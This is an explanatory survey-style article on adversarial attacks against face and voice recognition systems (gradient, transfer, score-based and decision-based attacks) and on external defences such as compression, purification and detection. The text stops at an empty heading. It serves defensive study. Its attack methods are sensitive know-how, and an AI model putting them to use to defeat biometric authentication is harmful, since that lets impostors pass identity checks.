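# Defending black-box biometric classifiers against adversarial attacks: what input transformation and attack detection can and cannot do

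## Biometric recognition, adversarial examples and the meaning of black box

Biometric recognition is the automatic recognition of people from physical or behavioural traits, such as their faces, voices, irises or fingerprints. People use it to unlock their phones, banks use it to approve payments, and border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports. Most of these systems now use neural networks. An attacker can make a neural network give the wrong output by deliberately altering its input, often too slightly for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

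The organisation that runs a biometric system often did not build it. It buys a compiled program or rents an online service, and can neither inspect the recognition model nor retrain it. It therefore cannot use adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *RobFR* that this was the most robust of the face recognition defences they compared, though it reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat. The operator has to use an external defence, which works without access to the model's weights, architecture or training. Such a defence can change every input before recognition to try to destroy any adversarial alteration, or it can screen inputs and reject suspicious ones. How much either approach can achieve depends on how the recognition system reaches its decision and on who knows what about it.

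### From photograph to decision

A biometric system works in two stages, enrolment and recognition, whether it uses faces, fingerprints or irises (Jain, Deb and Engelsma, *Biometrics*, 2021). At enrolment, a sensor captures the trait, a feature extractor reduces it to a compact representation, and the system stores the result under the person's name. At recognition, the system captures a new sample and extracts its representation in the same way, and a matcher compares it with the stored one. The representation may be a list of minutiae (the points where ridges end or fork) for fingerprints, or a binary code for irises. For faces, it is nearly always the output of a neural network.

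When a camera at a door takes a photograph, a face detection model finds the face and draws a box around it. Software crops the picture to the box, rotates and scales the crop so that the eyes and mouth land in standard positions, and resizes it to the dimensions the recognition model accepts. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, these were 112 by 112 pixels, or 37,632 numbers across the three colour channels. These steps affect accuracy. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a gain from 98.87% to 99.63% for the model FaceNet from alignment after detection. The steps also affect attackers, since an alteration computed for one detector's crop can become much less effective when the target system uses a different detector.

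The recognition model then turns the prepared crop into an embedding, a list of numbers, typically a few hundred long. Its developers trained it so that two photographs of one person give embeddings that point in nearly the same direction, and photographs of different people do not. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity:

$$s(x, r) = \frac{f(x) \cdot f(r)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert f(r) \rVert}$$

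Here $x$ is the new photograph, $r$ is the enrolled reference photograph, and $f(x)$ and $f(r)$ are their embeddings. The dot stands for the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The result lies between −1 and 1. If it reaches a threshold $\tau$, the system declares a match.

Some papers use the squared distance $D$ between embeddings scaled to length one. This is equivalent to using the cosine similarity $s$, because $D = 2 - 2s$, except that a low number then means a match. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised each model's accuracy on a standard set of face pairs. Their figures convert to a cosine similarity of about 0.42 for FaceNet, 0.28 for the model ArcFace and 0.16 for a small network meant for phones, so a similarity of 0.34 would be a match for ArcFace but not for FaceNet. The threshold also depends on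 how it was chosen. Deb, Mistry and Parthe (2023), in *AdvBiom*, put ArcFace's at 0.36, because they wanted to hold wrongful acceptances to 0.1% rather than maximise accuracy.

Voice recognition also ends with a comparison and a threshold, but it starts with a one-dimensional waveform of thousands of samples per second. Software typically cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and passes the result to a network that produces one embedding for the whole utterance. Voice needs no equivalent of face detection and alignment, though many systems remove silence. Older designs store a statistical model of the speaker's sounds instead of an embedding. The digital identity *Glossary* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still lists one such model, the Gaussian mixture model, among its examples of a biometric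 reference.

### Verification, identification and two ways to be wrong

Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as checking whether a traveller is the person to whom a passport was issued. Identification is a one-to-many search for a new face among everyone enrolled. In *open-set* identification, the person may not be enrolled, so the system needs a threshold that allows it to return no match. Researchers developed most of the theory of adversarial examples on a different task, *closed-set classification*, in which a classifier always picks one label from a fixed list. Deb and colleagues point out that deployed face recognition systems can't work this way because the list of people changes after training. Developers may train the network as a classifier, but they then discard its final layer and keep the embeddings.

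Describing the accuracy of a system with a threshold takes more than a single percentage, as the NIST computer scientist Patrick Grother explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). The two numbers needed are the false match rate (FMR), which is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares a match, and the false non-match rate (FNMR), which is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that it wrongly declares a non-match. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR, so the operator can't improve both by adjusting the threshold.

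Searches make this trade-off much harsher because each one involves many comparisons. With 12 million people enrolled, an FMR of one in a million would produce about a dozen false matches per search. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) works through a case of this size, in which the FMR has to be around one in five billion to keep false alarms to about one in 400 searches for people who are not enrolled. When false alarms were limited to one in a thousand such searches, even the two best algorithms missed 3 to 5% of the people who were enrolled. Police investigators often avoid the problem by setting no threshold and having staff review a ranked list of candidates.

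These rates are the baseline for judging both attacks and defences. At an FMR of 0.1%, one impostor in a thousand gets in without altering anything. A defence adds to the system's existing wrongful rejections if its cleaning blurs the features of honest users' faces or its detector refuses some of those users.

### Norms and budgets

An adversarial example usually starts from an ordinary input $x$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$, called the perturbation, and submits $x' = x + \delta$. To make the problem well defined, researchers cap the size of $\delta$, measured by some norm, at a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The most common norm is the maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon = 8$, the attacker may move every value up or down by as much as 8. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary length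 of $\delta$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Budgets under the two norms are not interchangeable, because moving all 37,632 values of a face crop by 8 is a change of size 8 in the maximum norm and about 1,552 in $\ell_2$.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights $w$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by the sum of $w_i \delta_i$ over all inputs. If the attacker sets each $\delta_i$ to $+\epsilon$ where the weight is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative, every term increases the output, and the total change is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

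In an illustrative case, $n$ is 37,632, every weight has size 0.01, and $\epsilon$ is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The coordinated perturbation moves the output by about 11.8. Random plus and minus signs of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move it by about 0.06. This nearly 200-fold difference is why a system can tolerate camera noise and still fail under a deliberate change that is no larger. It also means that training on noisy images gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one digit-recognition network on images with random noise of the same size as the attack, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

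The budget is used for convenience and only roughly tracks what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is invisible but can produce an enormous change in either norm. Deb and colleagues show an adversarial face made by slightly moving facial landmarks, with no additive noise pattern. ArcFace gave it a similarity score of 0.33 against the original, just under the 0.36 needed for a match. A defence tested only within an $\ell_\infty$ budget has not been tested against attacks like this.

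### The gradient-sign attack and its iterated form

Real networks are not linear, but over a small enough region they behave as if they were, and the gradient plays the part of the weights. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $y$ is the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The attacker therefore moves every pixel value in one step, by the full budget, in the direction that raises the loss.

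A face matcher has no label to get wrong, so Yang and colleagues replace the loss with the squared distance $D(x, r)$ between the embeddings of the input and a reference photograph:

$$x' = x \pm \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x, r)\big)$$

With the plus sign and a reference photograph of the same person, the attack pushes the two embeddings apart, which is called dodging (sometimes obfuscation). With the minus sign and a photograph of someone else, it pulls the embeddings together, which is called impersonation.

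FGSM is crude. Its designers built it to be fast rather than optimal, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes, and a gradient measured at the starting point goes stale as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and measures the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_t \pm \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} D(x_t, r)\big)\Big)$$

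Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, the gradient is taken at $x_t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ returns the result to the permitted region around the original $x$. For the maximum norm, it clips any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to that limit, and any value outside the valid pixel range back into that range. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, ran a variant of this attack with momentum for 100 steps, with $\epsilon = 8$ and a step size of 0.12. Without clipping, a pixel value that moved in the same direction at every step would change by 12 levels, exceeding the limit of 8.

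PGD became the standard benchmark attack largely through Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is based on image classifiers and assumes that the attacker has the gradients of the system under attack. A pair of face examples from Deb and colleagues shows the difference between one step and many. The similarity between a photograph and its altered copy, which would be 1 with no alteration, fell to 0.27 under single-step FGSM and to 0.12 under multi-step PGD. Both are below ArcFace's 0.36, though the PGD image was also more visibly altered.

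### A worked example

Suppose a system has a match threshold of 0.34. An impostor's photograph scores 0.05 against the victim's reference, so the system rejects it. The impostor then perturbs the photograph and raises the score to 0.45, which is a match and therefore a successful impersonation. A genuine user scores 0.60 against their own reference. After a perturbation lowers the score to 0.20, the system no longer recognises them, which is a successful dodge.

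A defence only needs to move the score back across the threshold of 0.34. To stop the impersonation, it must lower the score of 0.45 by a little more than 0.11, which can still leave it far above the original 0.05. To undo the dodge, it must raise the score of 0.20 by 0.14. But the defence also acts on inputs from honest users, and one who scores 0.38 in poor light will be rejected if it lowers that score by more than 0.04.

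An attack on a face matcher can succeed at impersonation without succeeding at dodging. A classifier that labels a picture of Alice as Bob no longer labels it Alice, but a matcher makes each comparison separately. An impostor's altered photograph might score 0.45 against the victim and 0.50 against the impostor's own police photograph, matching both. In *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that most of the examples that impersonated successfully under earlier methods failed to dodge when the attacker had no access to the target model. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the wrong output they aim for, is therefore meaningless unless the aim is stated. Impersonation is generally harder, because the altered photograph's embedding has to be close to one particular person's, while a dodge only has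 to move it far enough from the attacker's own.

### Three questions inside "black box"

Both formulas use the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the model's weights. Researchers therefore usually distinguish white-box attackers, who have the weights, from black-box attackers, who do not. In work on external defences, though, authors use "black box" to answer three separate questions, and they don't always say which one they mean.

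A defender working outside the model can see only its inputs and outputs, which is normal for commercial systems. Even NIST receives face recognition algorithms as compiled libraries, and it measures their error rates over millions of searches without describing how they operate. An operator in this position can still log every request, alter images before they reach the model, and decide how much of the model's output to pass on.

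The attacker's access to a model can't be inferred from the defender's. For example, a company may rent a recognition service whose model it cannot open, but if the service runs on published weights, such as the public checkpoints of FaceNet or ArcFace, an attacker who guesses which ones can download them. Attackers may also have partial access. Croft and colleagues gave their attacker the recognition model but hid the preprocessing, so their setting was white-box for the model and black-box for the preprocessing.

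An attacker with no access to the model's weights may still know about the defence. For example, they may know that the operator compresses every upload, because the documentation mentions it or because the defence is a product on sale. An attack designed to take the defence into account is called adaptive, and one that ignores it is called non-adaptive.

Treating these three questions as one causes real problems. Kilany and Mahfouz define a black-box attacker as one who does not know the architecture, the parameters or the defence methods, and a white-box attacker as one who knows all of them. This definition has no name for an attacker who lacks the weights but knows about the filter, who is probably the attacker an operator should worry about most. Under it, a paper can also claim robustness "in the black-box setting" when its attacks did not account for the defence. Such a claim is hard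 to assess without answers to all three questions.

### How attackers work without the weights

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, group attacks by the information each one uses. They avoid labels such as "oracle attack" because these don't make clear what that information is. Three of their groups need no access to the target model's weights.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model or downloads a public one, uses a method such as PGD to create an adversarial example for it, and submits that example to the real target. This works because models trained separately on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so an adversarial example for one is often adversarial for another. The attacker does not need to send the target anything before the attempt itself, so a defence that looks for suspicious series of requests has little to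 detect.

In a score-based attack, the attacker queries the target and reads the similarity or confidence score it returns. By changing the input slightly and noting how the score changes, the attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing the weights. Estimating a single gradient for a 112-by-112 colour face one pixel value at a time would take 37,633 queries, so practical methods use fewer, for example by testing many pixels together along random directions.

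Decision-based attacks need only the system's final answer, match or no match. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an input that already gets the answer the attacker wants, such as a photograph of the victim for impersonation. The attacker takes a small random step sideways, then a small step towards their own photograph, and keeps the new image only if the system still accepts it as the victim. Repeating these steps moves the image along the border between acceptance and rejection until it looks like the attacker but still matches the victim. Hiding the scores therefore slows the attacker but does not prevent the attack.

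As described, these attacks all alter numbers in a digital file. Holding a mask or a printed photograph up to the camera is instead a presentation attack, which NIST defines as a presentation to the capture device that aims to interfere with the system's operation. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds forged or untrusted media, such as video, straight into the software as if it had come from the camera. The categories can overlap, since an injected image may carry an adversarial perturbation, and a perturbation can be printed and worn. In one trial in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), an adversarial sticker on the wearer's face cut the similarity from 0.91 to 0.27, with no tampering after the camera captured the image.

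## How input transformation and purification work

All defences that clean inputs assume that a mild disturbance, such as compression, will spoil the attack but leave the person recognisable. The attacker's perturbation is a precise pattern of tiny adjustments computed for one image and one model, so a small change should disrupt it. The features that identify a face or voice should survive because they are spread across the whole sample and much of the information is repeated.

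*Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (Sun, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains why compression and resizing can remove an imperceptible perturbation. Neighbouring pixels in a natural image are strongly correlated, so its main structure survives when individual values change, but the perturbation sits in the fine detail that compression and resizing discard. The paper tested 100 portraits with protective perturbations, which people add to their own pictures to stop software from editing or animating them. With a protection called DF-RAP, edits of the protected portraits had a structural similarity of 0.51 to edits of the originals (identical images score 1). After JPEG compression and shrinking to half size, the similarity rose to 0.88, so most of the protection was lost, even though DF-RAP was designed to survive compression.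 Another protection, FaceLock, held up better, with similarity rising only from 0.52 to 0.60. These tests used editing models, so the result applies to face recognition only by analogy.

Adversarial perturbations can survive input transformation. *AEGIS* (2025) adds perturbations to 3D facial avatars so that face recognition no longer matches them to their owners. Across 49 transformations, including heavy JPEG compression, blur and downscaling, a recogniser verified the avatars of 60 people only 0.44% of the time on average, and never more than 3.33%. A neural face-restoration program removed the visible traces of the perturbation, but the recogniser still did not match the faces, presumably because the program kept the altered features as part of the face. These perturbations were strong. A milder version that looked better was less durable, with an average verification rate of 4.83%.

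Stickers and printed patches alter a small area with no limit on how much each pixel changes, and a denoising model can hardly restore the clean image there, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024). More generally, *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists slow speed and weakness against attacks that aren't limited to small changes as the two main limitations of existing purifiers.

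### Rounding, compressing and smoothing

Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, start from values between 0 and 1 and keep $i$ bits by computing

$$T(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i - 1)\,x\big)}{2^i - 1}$$

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) reduces pixel values to three bits, which leaves 8 levels. On a scale from 0 to 255, they are about 36.4 apart: 0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255. If an attacker raises a pixel from 130 to 138, both values round to 146 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises a pixel from 124 to 132, the first value rounds to 109 and the second to 146, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 37.

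These two cases balance out. When pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 8 crosses a rounding boundary about 22% of the time, and each crossing changes the value by 36.4, so the average change is still 8. If a network just added up the effects of all its pixels, rounding would, on average, leave the effect of a coordinated perturbation unchanged. But real networks are not linear, and rounding also introduces errors unrelated to the attack. Those errors can push an image back across the decision boundary if the attack has only just moved it over.

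The results of Xu and colleagues fit this account. They rounded pixel values to 4 bits per colour channel before giving the images to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier correctly labelled 82 to 84% of examples from an attack that searches for the smallest change that works, but only 5% of those from the cruder gradient-sign attack, whose perturbations were about three to five times as large in $\ell_2$. An attacker who knows about the rounding can also exploit it. Values of 0.49 and 0.51 look like the same grey to a person, but rounding to a single bit per pixel turns them pure black and pure white, so the attacker can hide any drawing in a picture that looks uniformly grey. Xu and colleagues therefore advise against using such a filter as a defence on its own.

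JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of frequencies instead of pixel values. The encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to write each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, generally in larger steps for the finer ones, so many weak, fine patterns become zero. Audio codecs such as MP3 do something similar and discard what a listener is unlikely to hear. An attacker who wants an inaudible perturbation has reason to hide it in the parts of the sound that these codecs discard.

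A median filter slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. This removes isolated extreme values but preserves edges, so it works best against attacks that change a few pixels a lot. A low-pass filter, such as Gaussian blur, keeps gradual variation and removes rapid variation. Low-pass filtering in voice recognition assumes that speech lies at lower frequencies than the perturbation, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*. However, an attacker does not have to confine the perturbation to higher frequencies.

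These operations also affect inputs that have not been attacked. The ImageNet classifier of Xu and colleagues correctly classified 69.7% of unaltered images. Reducing the images to 4 bits lowered accuracy to 68.0%, a median filter with a 2-by-2 window lowered it to 65.4%, and a 3-by-3 window lowered it to 62.1%.

### Random operations

Random cropping and resizing shift the perturbation relative to the pixel grid. Guo and colleagues took 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from each 224-by-224 image, enlarged each crop to full size, and averaged the classifier's predictions. This method suits object recognition better than face recognition, because each crop holds only 16% of the picture and face recognition models are designed for whole faces with the eyes in standard positions. An operator who rents the model would also need 30 queries for each decision. Changing the image size by a few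 pixels alters the face less, but it also disturbs the attack less.

Because random changes mostly cancel out, a defender can add noise much larger than the perturbation without doing much harm. The noise leaves the perturbation in place but moves the input to a nearby point, where the perturbation may no longer work because the attacker did not compute it for that point.

Guo and colleagues also tested two more elaborate operations that use randomness. Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixel values and looks for the smoothest image $z$ that agrees with them:

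$$\min_z \; \lVert M \odot (z - x) \rVert_2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

Here $M$ is 1 for kept pixels and 0 for the others, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness counts. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5-by-5-pixel patches of clean images, drawn from a database of a million. It replaces each patch of the input with one of the ten most similar patches, chosen at random. The result contains no pixel that the attacker changed, but a quilted face would be made of pieces of other pictures. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that quilting lowers accuracy on clean images even for ordinary objects.

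### Differentiable or not, fixed or random

How an attacker can respond to a transformation they know about depends on whether it is differentiable and whether it always gives the same output for the same input. In practice, "differentiable" means that standard software can pass a gradient back through the transformation.

| Operation | Differentiable? | Fixed or random? |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction, audio quantisation | No | Fixed |
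| JPEG, MP3 and other codecs | No | Fixed |
| Median filter | Yes | Fixed |
| Low-pass filter, averaging, downsampling | Yes | Fixed |
| Random cropping and resizing | Yes, for each draw | Random |
| Added noise | Yes | Random |
| Total variation minimisation with dropped pixels | No | Random |
| Image quilting | No | Random |

The audio entries follow Chen and colleagues, who classified 22 voice transformations in this way, and the last two follow Guo and colleagues.

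The gradient attacks described earlier need to know how the score changes with each input value. When a transformation $T$ comes before the recognition model, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\, s\big(T(x), r\big) = J_T(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u\, s(u, r)\Big|_{u = T(x)}$$

where $J_T$ is the matrix of derivatives of $T$. Rounding is flat between its jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The product is then zero as well and gives the attacker no direction to follow. A random transformation does produce a gradient, but one that is correct only for that particular draw and may be wrong for the next. Guo and colleagues favoured total variation minimisation and quilting because they combine both obstacles. Neither obstacle removes the weakness in the model, and attackers have found ways to approximate the missing gradient and to average over the random draws.

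An operator with a sealed system cannot use some published input defences. Eight of the transformations that Chen and colleagues tested act on the acoustic features inside the recogniser, which the operator cannot reach. Guo and colleagues report that their best defence stopped 90% of black-box attacks, but in that experiment they had trained the classifier on transformed images, which the operator cannot do. The "anti-adversary" layer in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) needs the classifier's gradients to shift each input in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence in its current answer. This does not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and it hinders an attacker who is still searching for an adversarial example. But if an example already fools the classifier when it arrives, the layer would reinforce the wrong answer.

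### Purifiers that model normal inputs

A filter treats every image alike. A purifier uses a model of what normal inputs look like and moves the image towards it. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) states the aim for a classifier $c$, a purifier $P$, a clean image $x$ and its adversarial version $x_a$:

$$c(P(x_a)) = c(x) \quad \text{and} \quad c(P(x)) = c(x)$$

The purifier must restore the classifier's original answer for an altered image and leave the answer unchanged for a clean one. For a face matcher, this means the similarity score must fall on the same side of the threshold as it would without the attack or the purifier.

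Meng and Chen's *MagNet* (2017) uses an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image and then rebuilds it. They trained it only on normal images, so it rebuilds those well and unusual ones badly. As *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes, the defence first measures the reconstruction error, the distance between the image and its rebuilt version, and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold set on normal data. Otherwise, it passes the rebuilt version to the classifier. The error check is meant to catch large perturbations, and the rebuilding to remove small ones. *Security Matters* (2018) notes that MagNet can also hold several autoencoders and choose one at random for each input.

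PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, searches for a more likely image close to the input. It uses a PixelCNN, a generative network that predicts each pixel value from the pixels before it, and replaces each value in turn with the most probable one within a fixed distance of the input value. If that distance is 16 and the attacker has left a pixel at 138, the purifier can choose any value from 122 to 154. This limit keeps the result close to the input, but the purifier cannot undo larger changes. *Privacy Preserving Defense For Black Box Classifiers Against On-Line Adversarial Attacks* (Theagarajan and Bhanu, 2021) classes PixelDefend, MagNet and Defense-GAN as black-box defences, and its own method runs several purifiers in a loop until an image passes a check or is rejected.

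Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, replaces the image entirely. It relies on a generator $G$, a network trained to turn a short list of random numbers $z$ into a realistic image. For each input, the defence searches for the list whose image comes closest:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2$$

The classifier then receives $G(z^*)$ instead of the input. This projects the input onto the set of images that the generator can produce. That set should contain no adversarial patterns, but it may also not contain the user's face, in which case the nearest image in the set is of someone else.

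### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure, which *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls the canonical diffusion-based defence for images, uses such a model as a purifier. It starts by mixing the input with Gaussian noise $\eta$:

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\; x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_{t^*}}\; \eta$$

As the step $t^*$ increases, $\bar\alpha_{t^*}$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0, so a later step means more noise and less of the original image. The diffusion model then estimates the noise and removes it over many small steps, back to step 0. The perturbation should disappear along with the noise, because clean and adversarial images become harder to tell apart as noise increases and the model has learned to turn noisy images into natural ones. A version of this method that adds random noise before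 applying a denoiser can provide a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations.

Choosing $t^*$ is difficult because too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much forces the model to invent detail. Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, measured this trade-off on 500 ImageNet images. As they raised $t^*$ from 20 to 250 out of 1,000 steps, accuracy under attack rose from 43.4% to 68.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 81.2% to 76.6%. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, attribute this trade-off to uniform noise, which damages normal pixels as much as altered ones, so they vary the noise's strength across the image. Diffusion models also expect images of fixed dimensions, so the purifier GrIDPure, described in *Fragile by Design* (2025), cuts larger images into overlapping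 squares of 256 by 256 pixels and purifies them separately.

Diffusion purification is also slow. In tests by Lei and colleagues, DiffPure took about 11 seconds per ImageNet image, which is too long for unlocking a door or approving a payment. They trained a model to denoise images in one step, guided by a map of the input's edges to preserve the outlines. Their model took about 0.1 seconds, or 0.5 seconds for a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel face image.

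In voice recognition, most of the benefit of diffusion purification may come from the added noise alone. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, tested the steps of AudioPure, a diffusion purifier for sound, separately. Their attack raised the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common) from 1.25% to 69.35%. One step of AudioPure lowered it to 3.85%, and adding the noise without removing it afterwards lowered it to 4.05%. When they left out the noise and kept only the slight scaling of the signal, the rate stayed at 69.35%.

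Plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 did as well as AudioPure, at 3.80%. The attack could change each audio sample by at most 30 units. If the audio used the usual 16-bit scale, the noise had a standard deviation of about 330 units, roughly eleven times the attack's limit. The attack did not account for the defence, and the finding may not hold for images, where purifiers add more noise and need the denoiser to make the picture usable.

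Bai and colleagues then trained a network to choose part of the noise itself. Its training loss compares the original utterance $x$ with the purified version $\hat{x}$ and with the purified version of its adversarial copy, $\hat{x}_a$:

$$L = \max\big(0,\, m - s(x, \hat{x})\big) + \max\big(0,\, m - s(x, \hat{x}_a)\big)$$

The loss is zero once both similarities reach the margin $m$, which is 0.9 in the main version. A further term, left out here, keeps the noise small. Training needs a speaker recognition model that provides gradients, but it doesn't have to be the one the operator uses. A purifier trained with one model still removed most of the effect of attacks when placed in front of three others.

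All of these defenses also make recognition less accurate for honest speakers when there is no attack. The learned noise raised the equal error rate on clean speech from 1.25% to 1.75%, and AudioPure raised it to 2.90%. Compressing and decompressing the voice with a neural audio codec raised it to between 1.70% and 5.35%, depending on the codec. DAP, an earlier diffusion model, raised it least, to 1.65%, but left the error rate at 28.15% under the attack for which AudioPure had reduced it to 3.85%. On the three other recognition models, the learned noise caused a relative increase of 41% to 75% in clean error rates, which still stayed at or below 1.2%.

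### When cleaning changes the person

Purifying biometric images is harder than purifying general images. Changing the shape of a dog's nose still leaves a picture of a dog, but a similar change to a face may make it look like someone else's. The differences between two similar people can be as fine as the detail that a purifier removes or makes up. For example, the portrait purifier of Sun and colleagues compresses and shrinks the image to weaken the perturbation, then restores sharpness with super-resolution models that treat the face and background separately. These models fill in plausible detail based on what they learned from other images, so that detail may not match the person pictured.

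Even simple filters can destroy identity detail. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) tested several defences with FaceNet on photographs from the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection. On clean images, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.1% after JPEG compression and to 19.9% after smoothing. The paper's explanation is that face recognition depends on critical local features, and processing the whole image disrupts them. These losses are far larger than those Xu and colleagues found on ImageNet, and they should not be taken as typical. In the 2024 paper's own ImageNet tests, JPEG compression reduced one classifier's accuracy from 100% to 48.8% but another's only to 85.2%. The damage depends on the model as well as the filter, so an operator has to measure it on the system in use.

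DIFFender, the defence proposed in that paper, avoids most of the damage by redrawing only part of the image. It denoises the image in several ways, treats the areas where the results differ as the likely location of a patch, and redraws those areas. Accuracy on the clean faces stayed at 100%. This works for patches because they are confined to one area, but if a perturbation covers the whole face, the whole face would have to be redrawn.

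Another remedy is to include identity in the training, as the learned noise for voices does. *FaceGuard* (2020) trains a face purifier with a loss that penalises mismatches between the purified face and its owner. Other terms keep the result close to the original photograph and penalise unnecessary changes, and a detector checks that it looks like a real face. However, the identity term is only as good as the face matcher used in training. An operator with a sealed system would have to train with a different matcher from the one inside it, and a purified face that matches its owner on one may still score below the other's threshold.

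Researchers do not always test whether a purified face still matches its owner. Lei and colleagues tried their one-step purifier on 1,000 celebrity portraits that an attacker had altered to impersonate a chosen person. They counted a purification as successful if the face no longer matched the target, and the success rate was 86.8% with ArcFace and 97.8% with FaceNet. By that measure, a purifier that replaced every face with a stranger's would score close to 100%. The result shows that the purifier can stop impersonation, but not how often an honest user would still be recognized after purification.

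An operator can purify only the images that a detector has flagged, which Kilany and Mahfouz describe as a way to avoid high false rejection rates. Suppose purifying every image would cause the system to reject 5% of genuine users, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine users. If the two errors are independent, purifying only flagged images would cause the system to reject just 0.05% of genuine users. But any attack that the detector misses reaches the recognition model unpurified.

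## How attack detection works

An attack detector scores how suspicious each input looks, and the system refuses any input that scores above a threshold. Unlike cleaning, detection alerts the operator to a possible attack. Xu and colleagues point out that an online service could then identify malicious clients and exclude their inputs. They add that it is useful to detect even failed attempts, because an attacker who keeps searching may eventually find an input that works.

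The two measures of a detector's performance are the share of attacks it flags and the share of genuine inputs it flags by mistake. Lowering the detection threshold raises both. Most detectors evaluate each input by itself, while query-history detectors compare it with earlier inputs.

### What a detector needs to see

Some detectors need only the image or recording. Others also need the recognition model's answers, so the operator must be able to send the model extra inputs. A third kind needs activations, the numbers that the model's hidden layers produce. A sealed product or rented service does not expose its activations, so a black-box operator cannot use these detectors.

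Papers often blur these differences. Kilany and Mahfouz discuss a classifier trained on images, a statistical test on pixels and a network attached to a model's intermediate layers under a single heading. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates input-based from model-based detectors, but it describes the model-based group as white-box and includes in it methods that use only the model's outputs, which a black-box operator has.

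*Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) describes its detection pipeline as external because it leaves the model's weights and structure unchanged. But the method attaches auxiliary networks to the model's intermediate layers, so the operator would need access to those layers.

### Detectors that use only the input

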